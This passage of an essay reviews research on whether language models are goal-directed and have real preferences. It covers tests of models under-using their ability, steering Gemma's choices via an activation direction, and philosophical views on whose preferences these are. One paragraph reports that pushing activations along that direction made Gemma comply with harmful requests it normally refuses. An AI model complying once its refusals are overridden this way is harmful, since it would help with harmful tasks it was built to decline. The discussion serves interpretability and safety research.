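A model may also fail to use its full ability on a goal that someone has given it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the available blocks with an instrument that was typically off by 10%. Averaging four measurements of a block would halve that error. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once.

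Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, so the tests seem to measure a fairly general trait. However, a low score may reflect a competing goal, because developers often train models to give short answers. Much more capable models have since replaced all eight, so the scores can't be used to judge current ones. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, an agent handled instrumental goals well, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals still affected its behaviour.

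### A direction that controls choice

Mazeika and colleagues also looked inside their models, and found that internal activity predicted the fitted utilities more accurately in larger models. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, and also changed this activity to see whether the models' choices would change. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers fitted utilities to each model's choices between tasks, and then looked for a weighted sum of the activations that matched those utilities:

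score = w · x + b

Here *x* is the list of activations for a task, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. On tasks not used to find the weights, the scores correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

Such a score might only reflect a task's topic, so Gilg and colleagues changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. By default, Gemma's score was 4.52 points lower for harmful tasks than for harmless versions of them. When the prompt told the model to play an evil character, the score was 1.15 points higher for the harmful tasks. A comparison method that used a separate model's representation of the same conversations scored the harmful tasks lower in both cases.

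They then changed Gemma's activations while it read two tasks, adding a multiple of *w* for the words of one task and subtracting it for the words of the other. The change was about 6% of the activations' usual size. Gemma chose the task with *w* added about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose the other task about 99% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The same kind of intervention did not control Qwen's choices, so the causal evidence comes only from Gemma.

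Robson and Samuelson would call utilities fitted to answers "representational". Gemma's direction is closer to their "substantive" utility, a measurable signal that both matches choices and drives them. But it may not represent worth specifically, because it also distinguished true statements from false ones. Gilg and colleagues cite Yi-Long Lu and colleagues (2025), who found a single direction in another model that controlled judgements of value, sentiment and truth. The signal could therefore be something like assent. People can assent to something without valuing it, as when a patient accepts that he has a dental appointment tomorrow but wishes he didn't.

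Pushing activations along this direction also made Gemma comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. This result counts against the claim in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a model has zero chance of suggesting human flesh as a raw material for a paperclip factory. Values learned from text may make such an answer very unlikely, but a small change to the activations can evidently override them.

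### Whose preferences these would be

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that people answer questions for reasons and asks whether models do too. *Interpretationists*, like Dennett, approach this by asking whether ascribing beliefs and desires to a system explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, note that this view differs sharply from those that require consciousness. Goldstein and Lederman ascribe desires to language models where doing so predicts their behaviour well.

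Interpretationists can therefore accept the aversion to tedium as a real preference in the models whose choices it predicts. They have less reason to accept GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities, because such rankings can change with the task and did not predict effort in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment. A simpler hypothesis is that models want to write whatever suits the prompt. It explains why an appeal to do well improved the models' work, and why a school essay and a Reddit post produced different rankings.

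If a preference is identified by its internal role, as Sloman identifies motives, a good fit to behaviour is not enough to show that a model has one. The direction in Gemma meets this stricter requirement fairly well, since it varies with the model's preferences and controls its choices. Whether Qwen meets it is an open question. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* looks for both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argues that language models meet key conditions of the main theories of representation.

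On this view, preferences that change with context are not a problem in themselves, since a finch's preferences change with its need for water. The problem is that the model's preferences change between an essay and a video script, although nothing it needs depends on which one it is writing.

If a preference requires a history of selection, whether a model's internal state counts as one depends on which stage of training produced it. Learning to predict human text favours states that track what a writer would choose, so their function is to describe the writer. Later training with rewards favours states that produce approved answers, so their function is to steer the model's behaviour. The models' liking for questions they can answer very helpfully would therefore count as a preference. If no stage of training rewarded the aversion to tedium, it is a by-product, like the sound of a heartbeat,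 even though it affects what models do. Nobody has established which stage produced the direction in Gemma, so it is not yet known whether it counts as a preference under this theory.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that models cannot plausibly have the intentions that would give their words literal meaning. If they are right, a model that outputs the letter "A" has not given an answer, and Mazeika and colleagues did not record any choices. The objection applies less to Wang and colleagues' results, because a list of 40 temperatures is shorter than a list of 80 even if the lists are meaningless.

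Others hold that a model only plays a character. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) compares talk with chatbots to engagement with fiction. On this view, all the findings describe the helpful assistant that the model portrays by default, and the preferences belong to that character. The steering experiment does not refute this. An actor playing Macbeth keeps the character's ambition in mind, and it controls his delivery, but he doesn't want to be king of Scotland. The view would also predict the change in Gemma's scores under the evil prompt.

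The comparison with an actor is also weaker because an actor has wants of his own, apart from his character's. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences that stayed the same whatever character the model played, and found no clear sign of any. If there are none, it is misleading to say that the assistant's wants are not the model's own, because the model has no other wants. Gilg and colleagues therefore think that characters are better candidates than models for beings whose lives can go well or badly.

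Characters may also differ in how deeply they are part of the model. The direction the researchers found with the default assistant partly predicted the choices of every character they created by prompting. But when they used further training to turn Qwen into a sadist, neither the assistant's direction nor the sadist's predicted the other character's preferences.
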